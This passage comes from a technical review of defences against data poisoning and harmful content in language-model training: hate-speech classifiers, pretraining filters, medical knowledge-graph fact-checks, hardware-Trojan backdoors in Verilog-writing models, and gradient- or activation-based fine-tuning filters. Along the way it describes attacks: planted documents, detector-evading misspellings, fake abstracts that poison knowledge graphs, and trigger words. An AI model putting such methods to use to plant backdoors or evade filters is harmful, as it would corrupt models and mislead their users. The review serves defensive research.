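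### How developers build a classifier

Most small classifiers start from a pretrained model such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyses text rather than writing it. The developer gathers texts, labels each one harmful or harmless, and trains the model to predict the labels. Labelling takes the most work, so many developers now have an LLM label a large sample. They then train a small classifier to predict the LLM's labels, because the small model needs little enough compute to run over a whole dataset.

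The developers of HarmFormer, a classifier for web pages, worked this way in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). They had a language model label 3 million pages, a million from each of three web collections. They kept 258,000, discarding most of the safe pages so that the harmful categories would be well represented. HarmFormer trained on 90% of these, and on a test set of 5% it had an F1 score of 85%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

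F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same automatic labeller labelled the test pages, so the 85% measures how well HarmFormer reproduces that labeller's output, including its mistakes. The test set also has a far smaller share of safe pages than the web does, so precision on it is higher than it would be in use.

Becker and colleagues ran omni-moderation, a classifier that OpenAI offers free of charge, on the 7,838 hand-labelled texts of HateBench, of which 46% are hateful. They measured a recall of 85.4% and a precision of 82.3%, which imply a false positive rate of about 16%. At the same rates, in a set of 10 million documents of which 1% are hateful, the classifier would flag about 85,000 hateful documents and 1.6 million harmless ones, a precision of 5%. The real number of false positives would be much lower, because HateBench's harmless texts all concern identity groups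 and many contain swearing, while most web pages are about other subjects. The hateful documents that the classifier misses are a more direct worry. If a curator wants to leave no more than 100 planted documents, the rough limit from the backdoor experiments, a recall of 85.4% is enough only if the attacker plants fewer than about 685.

Recall depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. Moving the threshold made little difference for some detectors, including TweetHate, a small open classifier trained on tweets, but two others worked well only within a narrow range. Perspective, Google's classifier, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, so a curator who deleted every text it flagged in this group would have lost mostly harmless writing. One harmless text that detectors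 flagged was a cheerful remark from someone who was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to their own thresholds because it did not appear in the original study's results.

F1 treats a missed text and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who fears a few hundred planted documents and can accept losing some clean ones should set the threshold below the one that maximizes F1.

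An LLM judge can also screen texts directly. On HateBench, GPT-5-mini had 86.6% accuracy at separating hateful texts from harmless ones, compared with 85.9% for TweetHate, which is far cheaper to run. GPT-5-mini had higher recall (91.8% against 82.5%) but lower precision (81.7% against 86.5%). Its F1 varied by target, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. The main advantage of a judge is that a curator can change its instructions without collecting new labels. For a large dataset, it makes sense to run the small classifier on everything and use the judge only for texts near the classifier's threshold.

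### Training detectors on synthetic hate speech

Hateful posts are scarce in most collections, and platforms delete many of them, so researchers have used language models to generate more. In *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 between 50 and 200 real posts from a labelled collection and had it write 1,000 new ones. They trained small models on the result and tested them on held-out human posts. The table gives BERT's F1 score out of 100, averaged across the harmful and harmless classes.

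| Collection of tweets | Trained on all the human-labelled posts | ToxiCraft, 50 real posts | ToxiCraft, 200 real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and offensive language (AHSD) | 86.0 | 62.4 | 89.0 |
| The 2020 US election (HTPO) | 74.0 | 40.6 | 70.3 |
| Hate and offensive content (HASOC) | 58.2 | 15.2 | 58.9 |
| Sexism (CMS) | 85.2 | 53.2 | 86.3 |

With 200 real posts to start from, synthetic text did about as well as full human labelling on three of the four collections. For AHSD, Hui and colleagues could not rule out a data leak, which presumably means that GPT-4 may have seen the collection during its own training. A better test uses a collection that played no part in the generation. On HASOC, a detector trained with synthetic posts based on AHSD scored 67.3, and one trained on AHSD's human labels scored 54.7. These tests all used posts written by people, so they don't show how well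 such a detector finds hate speech written by a model.

Yan and colleagues did test that, using the output of PoisonSwarm. They trained HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on abusive Reddit comments, on 9,200 hateful and 9,200 harmless human-written posts. The resulting detector worked on human posts but did very badly on AI-written hate speech. They then replaced half of the hateful posts with AI-written ones and trained again. The new detector closed most of the gap and did no worse on human posts. The scores appear only in a chart, but the direction is clear for every target group tested.

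The experiment has a design weakness because all the harmless posts in the second training set came from people, so every AI-written post in it was hateful. The detector could have learned to treat a language model's style as a sign of hatred, which would produce good scores on AI-written hate speech without making it better at recognizing hatred. Such a detector would be a poor screen for web text, since about a quarter of crawlable pages contain AI text and nearly all of it is harmless. Adding harmless AI-written posts about the same groups to both the training and test sets would show whether training on AI-written hate speech improves detection of hatred.

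Yan and colleagues also name no separate generator for the test posts. Half of 9,200 is 4,600, the number of posts in their main PoisonSwarm experiment, so the AI-written posts for training and testing probably came from the same three models and procedure. The experiment shows that a detector can adapt to one known source of synthetic text, which is useful to a curator who has samples of the attacker's output. But an attacker could use other models, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well a detector would work on a source the curator has never seen.

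### Existing detectors on AI-written text

HateBench's results seem to contradict PoisonSwarm's. HateBench tested eight existing detectors on hand-labelled AI-written texts and on human posts from Measuring Hate Speech, the collection PoisonSwarm also used, and the detectors generally did better on the AI-written texts. Becker and colleagues repeated the test on the same texts in 2026 and found the same pattern. Each cell below gives the F1 from the 2025 study, then from the 2026 replication.

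| Detector | GPT-3.5's texts | GPT-4's texts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 / 0.909 | 0.824 / 0.746 | 0.742 / 0.663 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (older, then newer version) | 0.905 / 0.941 | 0.658 / 0.658 | 0.632 / 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.878 / 0.933 | 0.621 / 0.613 | 0.679 / 0.484 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 / 0.907 | 0.710 / 0.664 | 0.660 / 0.549 |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only one project trained its detector on human posts like those in its test. Yan and colleagues trained and tested on posts from one human collection, so only the AI-written posts were new to their detector. The detectors in HateBench had learned from other data, so the human posts from Measuring Hate Speech were new to them too. Those posts were also more varied than the AI-written text, as they were more scattered when Shen and colleagues plotted a sample of the texts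 by similarity.

The AI-written texts also differed. HateBench's simple requests often produced crude answers, which contain many of the identity terms and plain insults that most influenced the detectors' scores. PoisonSwarm turns harmless posts into hateful ones piece by piece, so its posts may keep more of the structure of ordinary writing. The simplest way to find out whether this affects detection would be to run the HateBench detectors on PoisonSwarm's posts, but nobody seems to have done so.

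Differences in labelling could add to the gap. Shen and colleagues labelled the generated posts using the United Nations' definition of hate speech and chose detectors whose definitions matched it. The human posts were labelled by a different project with its own method, so a detector can score lower on them because its definition of hateful content differs from that project's.

GPT-4's texts were harder to classify than GPT-3.5's, mainly because of false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts was 46.3% for GPT-4, down from 81.5% for GPT-3.5. Newer models' texts may be harder to classify in general, but the replication can't confirm this for the newest models. GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote no hate speech, so a test on their output can measure only false alarms.

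Some of the difference between the two columns of years comes from how the scores were calculated. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. Becker and colleagues' overall scores match the F1 for hateful texts alone, which rises with the share of hateful texts in the sample. On GPT-3.5's texts, 72% of which were hateful, a detector with 85% recall and a 16% false positive rate would have an averaged F1 of 0.82 and a hateful-only F1 of 0.89. With the same recall and false positive rate on GPT-4's texts, 31% of which were hateful, it would have an averaged F1 of 0.83 and a hateful-only F1 of 0.77. TweetHate's scores changed in the same way between the studies, so the detectors probably did not get better on GPT-3.5 and worse on human posts between 2025 and 2026.

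The same arithmetic matters for text obtained by jailbreaking, where the studies appear to conflict. Shen and colleagues found that detectors did about as well or slightly better on jailbroken output. OpenAI's service, for example, scored 0.798 on ordinary output and 0.814 on jailbroken output. Becker and colleagues write that every detector did worse on jailbroken output, by at least 0.1, but their own figures make this hard to accept. They report that one detector, BERT-HateXplain, had an F1 below 0.5 on ordinary output and about 0.72 overall, so it must have scored above 0.72 on jailbroken output. They may have reversed the direction of the difference.

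Only 14% of ordinary output was hateful, compared with 61% of jailbroken output. Because of this difference alone, the imaginary detector above would have a hateful-only F1 of 0.60 on ordinary output and 0.87 on jailbroken output. Its averaged F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. OpenAI's service gained much less than that, so it may have been a little worse at judging jailbroken text. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately for each kind of output would have avoided the confusion.

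### Unfamiliar generators and deliberate evasion

A classifier that works well on one generator's texts may work poorly on another's. In the replication, TweetHate had an F1 of 0.951 on texts from Vicuna and 0.579 on texts from OPT, both small open-weight models. Differences in the share of hateful texts explain part of this gap, but a curator who tested TweetHate only on Vicuna's output would have greatly overestimated its performance on OPT's. It's safer to leave at least one generator out of training and use it only for testing.

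Test scores can also mislead when the labels come from a model related to the detector. On the hand-labelled HateBench texts, omni-moderation had an F1 of 0.838, just behind TweetHate. On the replication's new texts, which GPT-5-mini had labelled, it scored 0.891 and no other detector passed 0.835. Becker and colleagues suspect that omni-moderation came out ahead because OpenAI made both it and GPT-5-mini. If the two models make the same mistake, it counts as a correct answer.

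Attackers can also edit a text until it gets past a detector. Shen and colleagues tried five published editing methods on 120 hateful texts, and the most effective, which swaps influential words, got past each of three detectors about 97% of the time. Becker and colleagues found that omni-moderation resisted these edits slightly better than the older service. But on a fresh sample, plain misspellings got past it 67% of the time, and a small manual check found that about 80% of those texts were as hateful as before.

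These edits usually take 100 or more queries to the detector for each text, so an attacker facing a private filter has to develop them on a substitute. Shen and colleagues trained local copies of three detectors on the detectors' outputs, and in the replication, edits that fooled a copy also fooled the real detector about 21% to 53% of the time. Retraining a public detector on private examples and never showing its scores to contributors removes much of the attacker's advantage. Neither step helps against poisoned text that looks harmless, because a detector of hateful text is not designed to flag it.

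### Filtering text before pretraining

Filters can also change what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to try to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this knowledge indirectly, with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. A language model first extracted technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then scored any training document that contained two or more of these terms. More than 91% of documents never reached the classifier, which saved computation. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

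The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. Guessing would give about 25% on the biology tests in the table.

| Filter | Documents removed from the last training stage | Biology, choosing among answers | Biology, each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
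| Keywords, then the classifier | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With either filter, models scored at the level of guessing on the stricter biology test, with no clear loss elsewhere. Scores on the first biology test stayed higher, possibly because models can often pick the right answer from how the choices are worded. The two-stage filter removed about half as many documents for almost the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold at only 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.0% of the last stage's data and 0.94% of the main pretraining data, compared with 8.4% of the main pretraining data for the keywords alone.

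The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still answer the questions when given the relevant passage, so filtering offers little protection for a model that can search the web.

Filtering toxic text has had weaker results. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the Safety Pretraining project, whose developers had filtered harmful web text, and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because facts about biology are precise and come from a few documents, while being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge. A model could therefore pick up these behaviours from almost any text, or from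 a few examples later.

Removing all toxic text may even make a model harder to correct, because a model that has seen hardly any may not represent toxicity clearly enough for later methods to suppress it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made their internal representation of toxicity more distinct, so methods for suppressing it afterwards worked better and did less damage to other abilities.

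This justifies keeping some toxic text, but it's a weak argument for keeping text that an attacker may have planted. A developer who wants a model to recognise hatred can add a labelled collection from a known source and still filter any text that strangers could have written. Correcting a model's general toxicity might also leave a backdoor in place.

A filter that deletes whole documents handles planted comments badly. A short abusive comment may hardly change a long article's score, and if it raises the score enough to trigger the filter, the article is deleted too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the offending tokens, using a classifier that scored each token. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced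 the models' ability in ordinary biology less than document filtering did.

The advantage grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly. For their largest model, the unfiltered equivalent needed about a thirtieth of the training computation with document filtering and less than a 7,000th with token filtering. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, although they had expected training on so little medical text to make this harder.

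Their results on imperfect labels may be the most useful to a curator. Classifiers that made many mistakes still worked when the researchers lowered the threshold to catch more, provided that the model trained on enough data. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could also improve on weak labels. However, nobody in this work was trying to evade the filter, and medical vocabulary is easier to spot than hostility. No one has yet tested whether the method would cut an abusive comment cleanly out of a page.

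Developers publish little detail about what they filter in practice. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, lists removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but does not give error rates or the share of text removed. The model's developers plan to use filters for individual kinds of harm on future training data.

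## Checking facts and code against domain knowledge

A hate speech classifier may not flag a false article about a drug, so a curator has to check the article's claims against known facts. Researchers have tried this in medicine, where large databases of them exist. Others have tried something similar with code that describes computer chips.

### How a knowledge graph checks a claim

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which links one thing to another by a relation. *BIOS* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (acetaminophen, may treat, fever), where acetaminophen is the painkiller also sold as paracetamol. The graph groups all the names for a thing under one entry, called a concept, so "type 2 diabetes" and "T2DM" refer to the same concept.

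Experts used to spend decades building these graphs by hand. Yu and colleagues used machine learning to extract one, called BIOS, from the papers and abstracts in PubMed, and within about a year it had 4.1 million concepts and 7.3 million triples. Most of the triples only classify things, such as (tumor cell, is a, cell). There are 2.86 million of these and the same number in reverse, which leaves far fewer about treatments or side effects.

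Alber and colleagues used BIOS in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, where they planted fake medical articles in The Pile. They first tried telling a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output, possibly because the models had not been trained to follow instructions.

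For their own method they cut BIOS down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples by dropping the synonyms. It works in four steps.

1. GPT-4 lists the medical claims in a passage as triples.
2. A program turns the parts of each triple into embeddings and finds the nearest concepts and relations in the graph. The embedding model learned from PubMed searches and the articles people clicked on, so "lung cancer" lands close to "lung carcinoma".
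3. The program looks for a triple in the graph that joins those matches. If there is none, it flags the claim.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the verdict.

The aspirin sentence below is their own example, and the other two are simple illustrations.

| Sentence | Nearest triple | In the graph? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol brings down a fever | (acetaminophen, may treat, fever) | Yes | Passes |
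| Paracetamol cures baldness | (acetaminophen, may treat, baldness) | No | Flagged |
| Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke | (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke) | No, and the sentence is negative | Passes |

The reversal corrects for embeddings that pair a statement with its opposite, but it also lets a negative claim pass whenever the graph lacks the positive one. If a real treatment is missing from the graph, a fake article claiming that it doesn't work would pass.

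### How many honest passages it flags

The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About four in five flagged passages were harmful, partly because most of the passages in the test were harmful. Let h be the harmful share of the test passages. The method missed 0.081h of all passages and, at 80% precision, wrongly flagged about 0.225h, so its accuracy should be 1 − 0.306h. Alber and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes h about 0.71. Wrongly flagged passages were then 16% of the total, and harmless passages were only 29%, so the method flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

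That false-positive rate is too high for a curator. In a million medical passages with 1,000 planted ones, the method would catch about 919 and flag about 560,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged passage in 600 would be poisoned. Deleting everything flagged would remove more than half of the medical text.

Fact-checking would probably work less well on whole articles, because each contains many claims. The same arithmetic on the results for single claims gives a false positive rate of about 48%. If the errors were independent, more than 99% of honest articles with ten claims would have at least one flagged. It would be better to remove an article only when at least seven of its ten claims are flagged. This rule would remove about 90% of articles in which every claim was false, and about 15% of honest ones. An attacker could get around it by putting one false claim among nine true ones,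 because such an article would average 5.2 flagged claims, against 4.8 for an honest article.

Some of these errors come from extracting the claims. In a comparison labelled "manual", where people presumably wrote out the triples, the published figures imply that the method flagged about 22% of harmless passages. The mix of passages seems to have been different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but better extraction would clearly help. When the team skipped extraction and drew triples straight from the graph, shuffling some to make false ones, the F1 for single claims was 99.3%. A high score was almost guaranteed, since every true claim in that test came from the graph.

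All these tests screened text written by models, to stop a poisoned chatbot from giving bad advice. Alber and colleagues did not use the method to filter a training set and then train a model on what was left. That would require running a large model over every medical document to extract its claims, which takes far more computation than running a small classifier.

### True claims that the graph lacks

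A claim can fail the lookup because it is false or because nobody has put it in the graph, so the choice of graph matters a great deal. Alber and colleagues also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government resource that joins more than 200 medical vocabularies. It captured only about 11% of true relationships, and they could not use it to get from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Recall rose to 94.5% with this graph, but the accuracy and precision imply that the method also flagged about 92% of harmless passages. Its precision of 72% was about the same as calling every passage harmful would give.

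Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, got better results from a newer release of the UMLS with a different method, called FAITH. It looks for the shortest path between the two concepts in a claim, even if the path runs through others, and scores the claim by how well the relations along that path agree with the one claimed. If either concept is missing from the graph, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

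Twenty British clinicians rated answers to medical questions, and FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, higher than any other automatic method tested. The answers came from three sources and covered 16 questions, so the correlation rests on at most 48 answers. FAITH was less reliable at finding the claim that a clinician considered most wrong, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. Its scores hardly changed when GPT-4o reworded the answers, which is encouraging for a curator who has to check text from several models.

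The "unverifiable" label also makes sense for a training set. A curator could delete text that contradicts the graph and judge unverifiable text by who published it. But FAITH's label only covers entities that are missing from the graph. A new use for an old drug would still get a poor score, because the graph contains both the drug and the disease and lacks only the link between them.

This kind of check is most likely to wrongly reject new findings. The first version of BIOS came out in January 2022, so a genuine report of a treatment discovered later would fail a check against it. Deleting every report that failed would leave a model to train on out-of-date medicine. Rebuilding the graph often would reduce the problem, but it would also bring in fake papers sooner.

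### Poisoning the reference

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how much damage one fake paper could do to a medical knowledge graph. They built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3.8 million abstracts. Software then used the graph to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Adding a single AI-written abstract moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs. They ran the test on their own copy, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to publish the fake paper.

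The 71.3% figure is for software that infers new links from the whole graph. Alber and colleagues use a simpler lookup, so an attacker would only need to get the extraction software to accept one false statement. Yang and colleagues also tested that step, using fake abstracts made by crudely editing real ones. Each of four extraction programs accepted a false link for at least 30% of the pairs they tried. Once the software accepts a false link, a false claim about that pair could pass the check as a known fact.

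BIOS has another weakness as a check on training data, because both draw on PubMed. A fake paper in PubMed could enter the training set and also supply the triple used to confirm it. BIOS is more useful for checking text from other sources, such as comments planted on web pages, because Yu and colleagues did not build it from such text. However, they imported 877,000 triples from Wikidata, which anyone can edit.

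Some entries are wrong even without an attacker. When Yu and colleagues tested their extraction software against Wikidata, its precision was 91% for "may treat" and 79% for "may cause". The test sets had only about 60 and 30 triples, so the true error rates are quite uncertain.

As a defence, Yang and colleagues tried a filter that removes suspicious links. At its strictest setting, it weakened the attack but also removed many real links. A check by GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the fake abstracts. A graph built from peer-reviewed papers resisted the attack better than one of the same size built from preprints, which are papers posted before review. Larger graphs with more kinds of entry also resisted better. Rare and new drugs were easier for the attack to promote.

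A curator could also require several independent papers to support each triple, which is feasible because BIOS records the sentences behind its extracted triples. But 35.5% of its terms appear only once in its source papers, so the rule would exclude any triple about them. This would remove much of the graph's already weak coverage of rare conditions.

### Hidden circuits in hardware code

Engineers describe a chip in code, often in a language called Verilog, before a factory makes it. Language models can now write this code, and an attacker can poison the examples they learn from. The usual aim is a hardware Trojan, a hidden piece of circuitry that leaks data or misbehaves under rare conditions. Once the chip is made, the company can't remove the Trojan with a patch, as it could with a flaw in software.

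Ordinary testing is a poor defence because it checks only whether the circuit gives the right outputs. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a Trojan that only copies the circuit's input into an extra storage cell, where an attacker might later extract it. The outputs stay correct, so the circuit passes every test.

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to clean the fine-tuning data before training. Each example pairs a written request with the code for a circuit, and SafeTune checks both.

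For the code, SafeTune draws a graph of which signals feed which operations. A neural network trained on circuits with and without Trojans estimates the chance that this circuit has one, and SafeTune discards the example if the chance is above a threshold. The network has learned what Trojans look like, so it may miss a new kind, whereas a medical knowledge graph lists what is true and raises false alarms about anything new.

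SafeTune computes an embedding of the request, which a small classifier uses to give the request a risk score. SafeTune then rewords the request several ways and keeps the version with the lowest score, to try to remove any trigger. It can also reword users' requests after the model is deployed.

To test it, the researchers used ChatGPT-5.1 to expand 70 known Trojans in five types of circuit into 2,500 examples. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples and then tried 125 requests that should set off a Trojan. The table gives the attack success rates.

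| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Cleaning the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording users' requests | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Cleaning the data made a difference of only three percentage points, or about four of the 125 requests, which chance alone could explain. Nearly all of the protection came from rewording requests, and the test of rewording favoured the defence because ChatGPT had instructions to alter words that looked like triggers. The full defence had little or no effect on how often the models wrote correct circuits.

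The paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples the filters caught, so it's hard to know why they failed. A likely explanation is that too many remained, since about 30 were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama models in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

The check on requests is also poorly suited to catching triggers that are ordinary words, because the researchers trained its classifier on scores based on suspicious words, odd numerical conditions and similar signs. One of the attacks that Yang, Hu and colleagues studied uses the word "security", which any engineer might put in a request.

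Their own defence works while the model is writing code, without using the training data. A small model reduces the request to what the circuit must do, so "a security 8-bit counter" becomes "8-bit counter". The main model then predicts the next piece of code from both versions of the request. When the predictions differ sharply, the method gives more weight to the reduced version. Against three published attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%.

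All three attacks put their triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does, the case the defence is designed for. An attacker could instead use a rare combination of real requirements as the trigger, which would remain after the defence strips the request. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that such triggers are impractical, partly because victims would seldom type them. That is probably true of attacks on the general public, but less so if the attacker knows what a particular company builds.

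Another option is to repair the model afterwards. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, poisoned a seven-billion-parameter model so heavily that it produced Trojans in 91% of tests. Fine-tuning it on clean examples reduced this to 30%. Doing so while also training it to imitate a second model that had seen only clean circuits reduced it to 16%. The repair used 5,000 examples known to be clean, so a company would still have to check some data, though far less than a whole training set.

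## Filtering fine-tuning data by its effect on the model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is correct and polite, so checking the examples' content or facts won't catch the problem. Most of the damage seems to come from a small part of the data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model's parameters resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on these examples, over 70% of attacks on the model succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions.

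Looking for unusual text doesn't help much when the poisoned examples read like ordinary answers. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, most settings of the anomaly detectors and LLM judge found none of them, and the best setting reached an F1 of 0.378. A curator can instead estimate how each example would change the model and drop those that would move it toward unwanted behavior.

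### DataShield

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for one group of texts from the average for another gives a direction that separates the groups. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such directions in *DataShield* to study why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals.

Two directions in Llama 3 8B's activations were found using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model starts its answer. The other separates answers that comply with a harmful request from answers that refuse it. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a model can become more compliant while still distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

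Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data made the model more compliant but left it able to recognise harm, and this seems to be what happened. After fine-tuning, the model's activations on a set of harmful requests moved a long way towards compliance and barely moved along the harmfulness direction. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also stayed clearly apart when plotted. The evidence that the model became more compliant is stronger than the evidence that it still recognises harm. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary, and the activations could reflect this whether or not the model uses it to decide when to refuse.

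DataShield turns the finding into a filter, which works in three steps.

1. Find the compliance direction. The researchers take 100 harmful prompts, each with one harmful answer and one refusal. At every layer, they subtract the average activations of the refusals from those of the harmful answers.
2. Choose a layer. For each layer, they calculate B / (B + W), where B is the spread between the two groups of answers along the direction and W is the spread within each group. They use the layer with the highest value, which was layer 14 for both Llama models they tested and layer 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B.
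3. Score each training example by how far its answer lies from the model's own answer in the compliance direction:

score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average activation over an answer at the chosen layer, and v is the compliance direction, scaled to length 1. If the projection onto v is 2 for the model's own answer and 5 for the training answer, the score is 3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give the training answer, so a high score means the example pushes it towards compliance.

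Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the last word of the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut against GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were and found a correlation above 0.9 for all three models. But they compared averages for whole datasets, some of which used stock phrases of acceptance and refusal. That is easier than ranking two ordinary answers, which the filter has to do.

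For the main experiment, they drew 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They removed the 2,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, as judged by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Each cell lists this percentage before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples, and after fine-tuning on the filtered set.

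| Model and dataset | DirectHarm4 requests | HarmBench requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 / 23.8 / 14.3 | 3.5 / 21.5 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 14.8 / 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 / 79.0 / 60.0 | 3.5 / 77.5 / 56.5 | 5.9 / 70.7 / 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 / 61.8 / 32.5 | 9.5 / 47.5 / 14.5 | 7.9 / 34.5 / 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 / 80.5 / 47.0 | 9.5 / 80.0 / 37.5 | 7.9 / 59.7 / 17.9 |
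| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 / 61.8 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 51.5 / 12.5 | 10.7 / 51.4 / 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5 / 78.5 / 51.3 | 6.5 / 83.5 / 48.0 | 10.7 / 76.2 / 37.6 |

Filtering reduced harmful answers in every case. With Alpaca, it brought Llama 3's rate of harmful answers almost back to its level before fine-tuning. With Dolly, all three models still answered about half or more of the DirectHarm4 requests, so they remained far less safe than the original models. The unfiltered figures for Qwen on Dolly are doubtful because the paper prints the same three numbers for a rival filter on Llama 3, probably through a copying mistake. The size of Qwen's improvement on Dolly is therefore uncertain.

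Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples led it to answer 91% of the DirectHarm4 requests harmfully, compared with 2% for the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and 37% for 1,000 random ones. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, found the worst examples almost as well (83% harmful answers). But training on the 1,000 it rated safest still led to 67% harmful answers, so a low classifier score did not show that an example was safe to train on.

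Zhang and colleagues don't report whether filtering made the models less useful. It may have, because the high-scoring Dolly examples tended to be open questions and brainstorming with long answers, which people often want from an assistant. The low-scoring ones were mostly classification and questions about a given passage. Zhang and colleagues also planted no poison in the data. Poison that teaches a model to comply should get a high score, but a backdoor with some other purpose might not.

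### Tracing harmful behaviour back to the data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular output, often using gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. If that gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of a harmful answer, training on the example should make that answer more likely.

A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing one for each of a million examples is impractical. Reddy and colleagues compress the gradients heavily and compute them only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Using a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, they scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset and removed the 20% of examples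 that matched best.

They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining data and attacked them by adding to each harmful request a string of characters computed to make a model more likely to comply with it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | No filter | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by LLM judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
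| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths and coding mostly changed little. The results are encouraging because examples found using the small Qwen model also affected Llama and Olmo.

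How the gradient filter compares with the LLM judge depends partly on how much data each removes. For Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest attack success rate was 35.0% with the judge, when it removed 10% of the data, and 30.3% with the gradient filter, when it removed 20%. When each removed 40%, the rates were 43.0% with the judge and 39.0% with the gradient filter, so neither was better than no filter.

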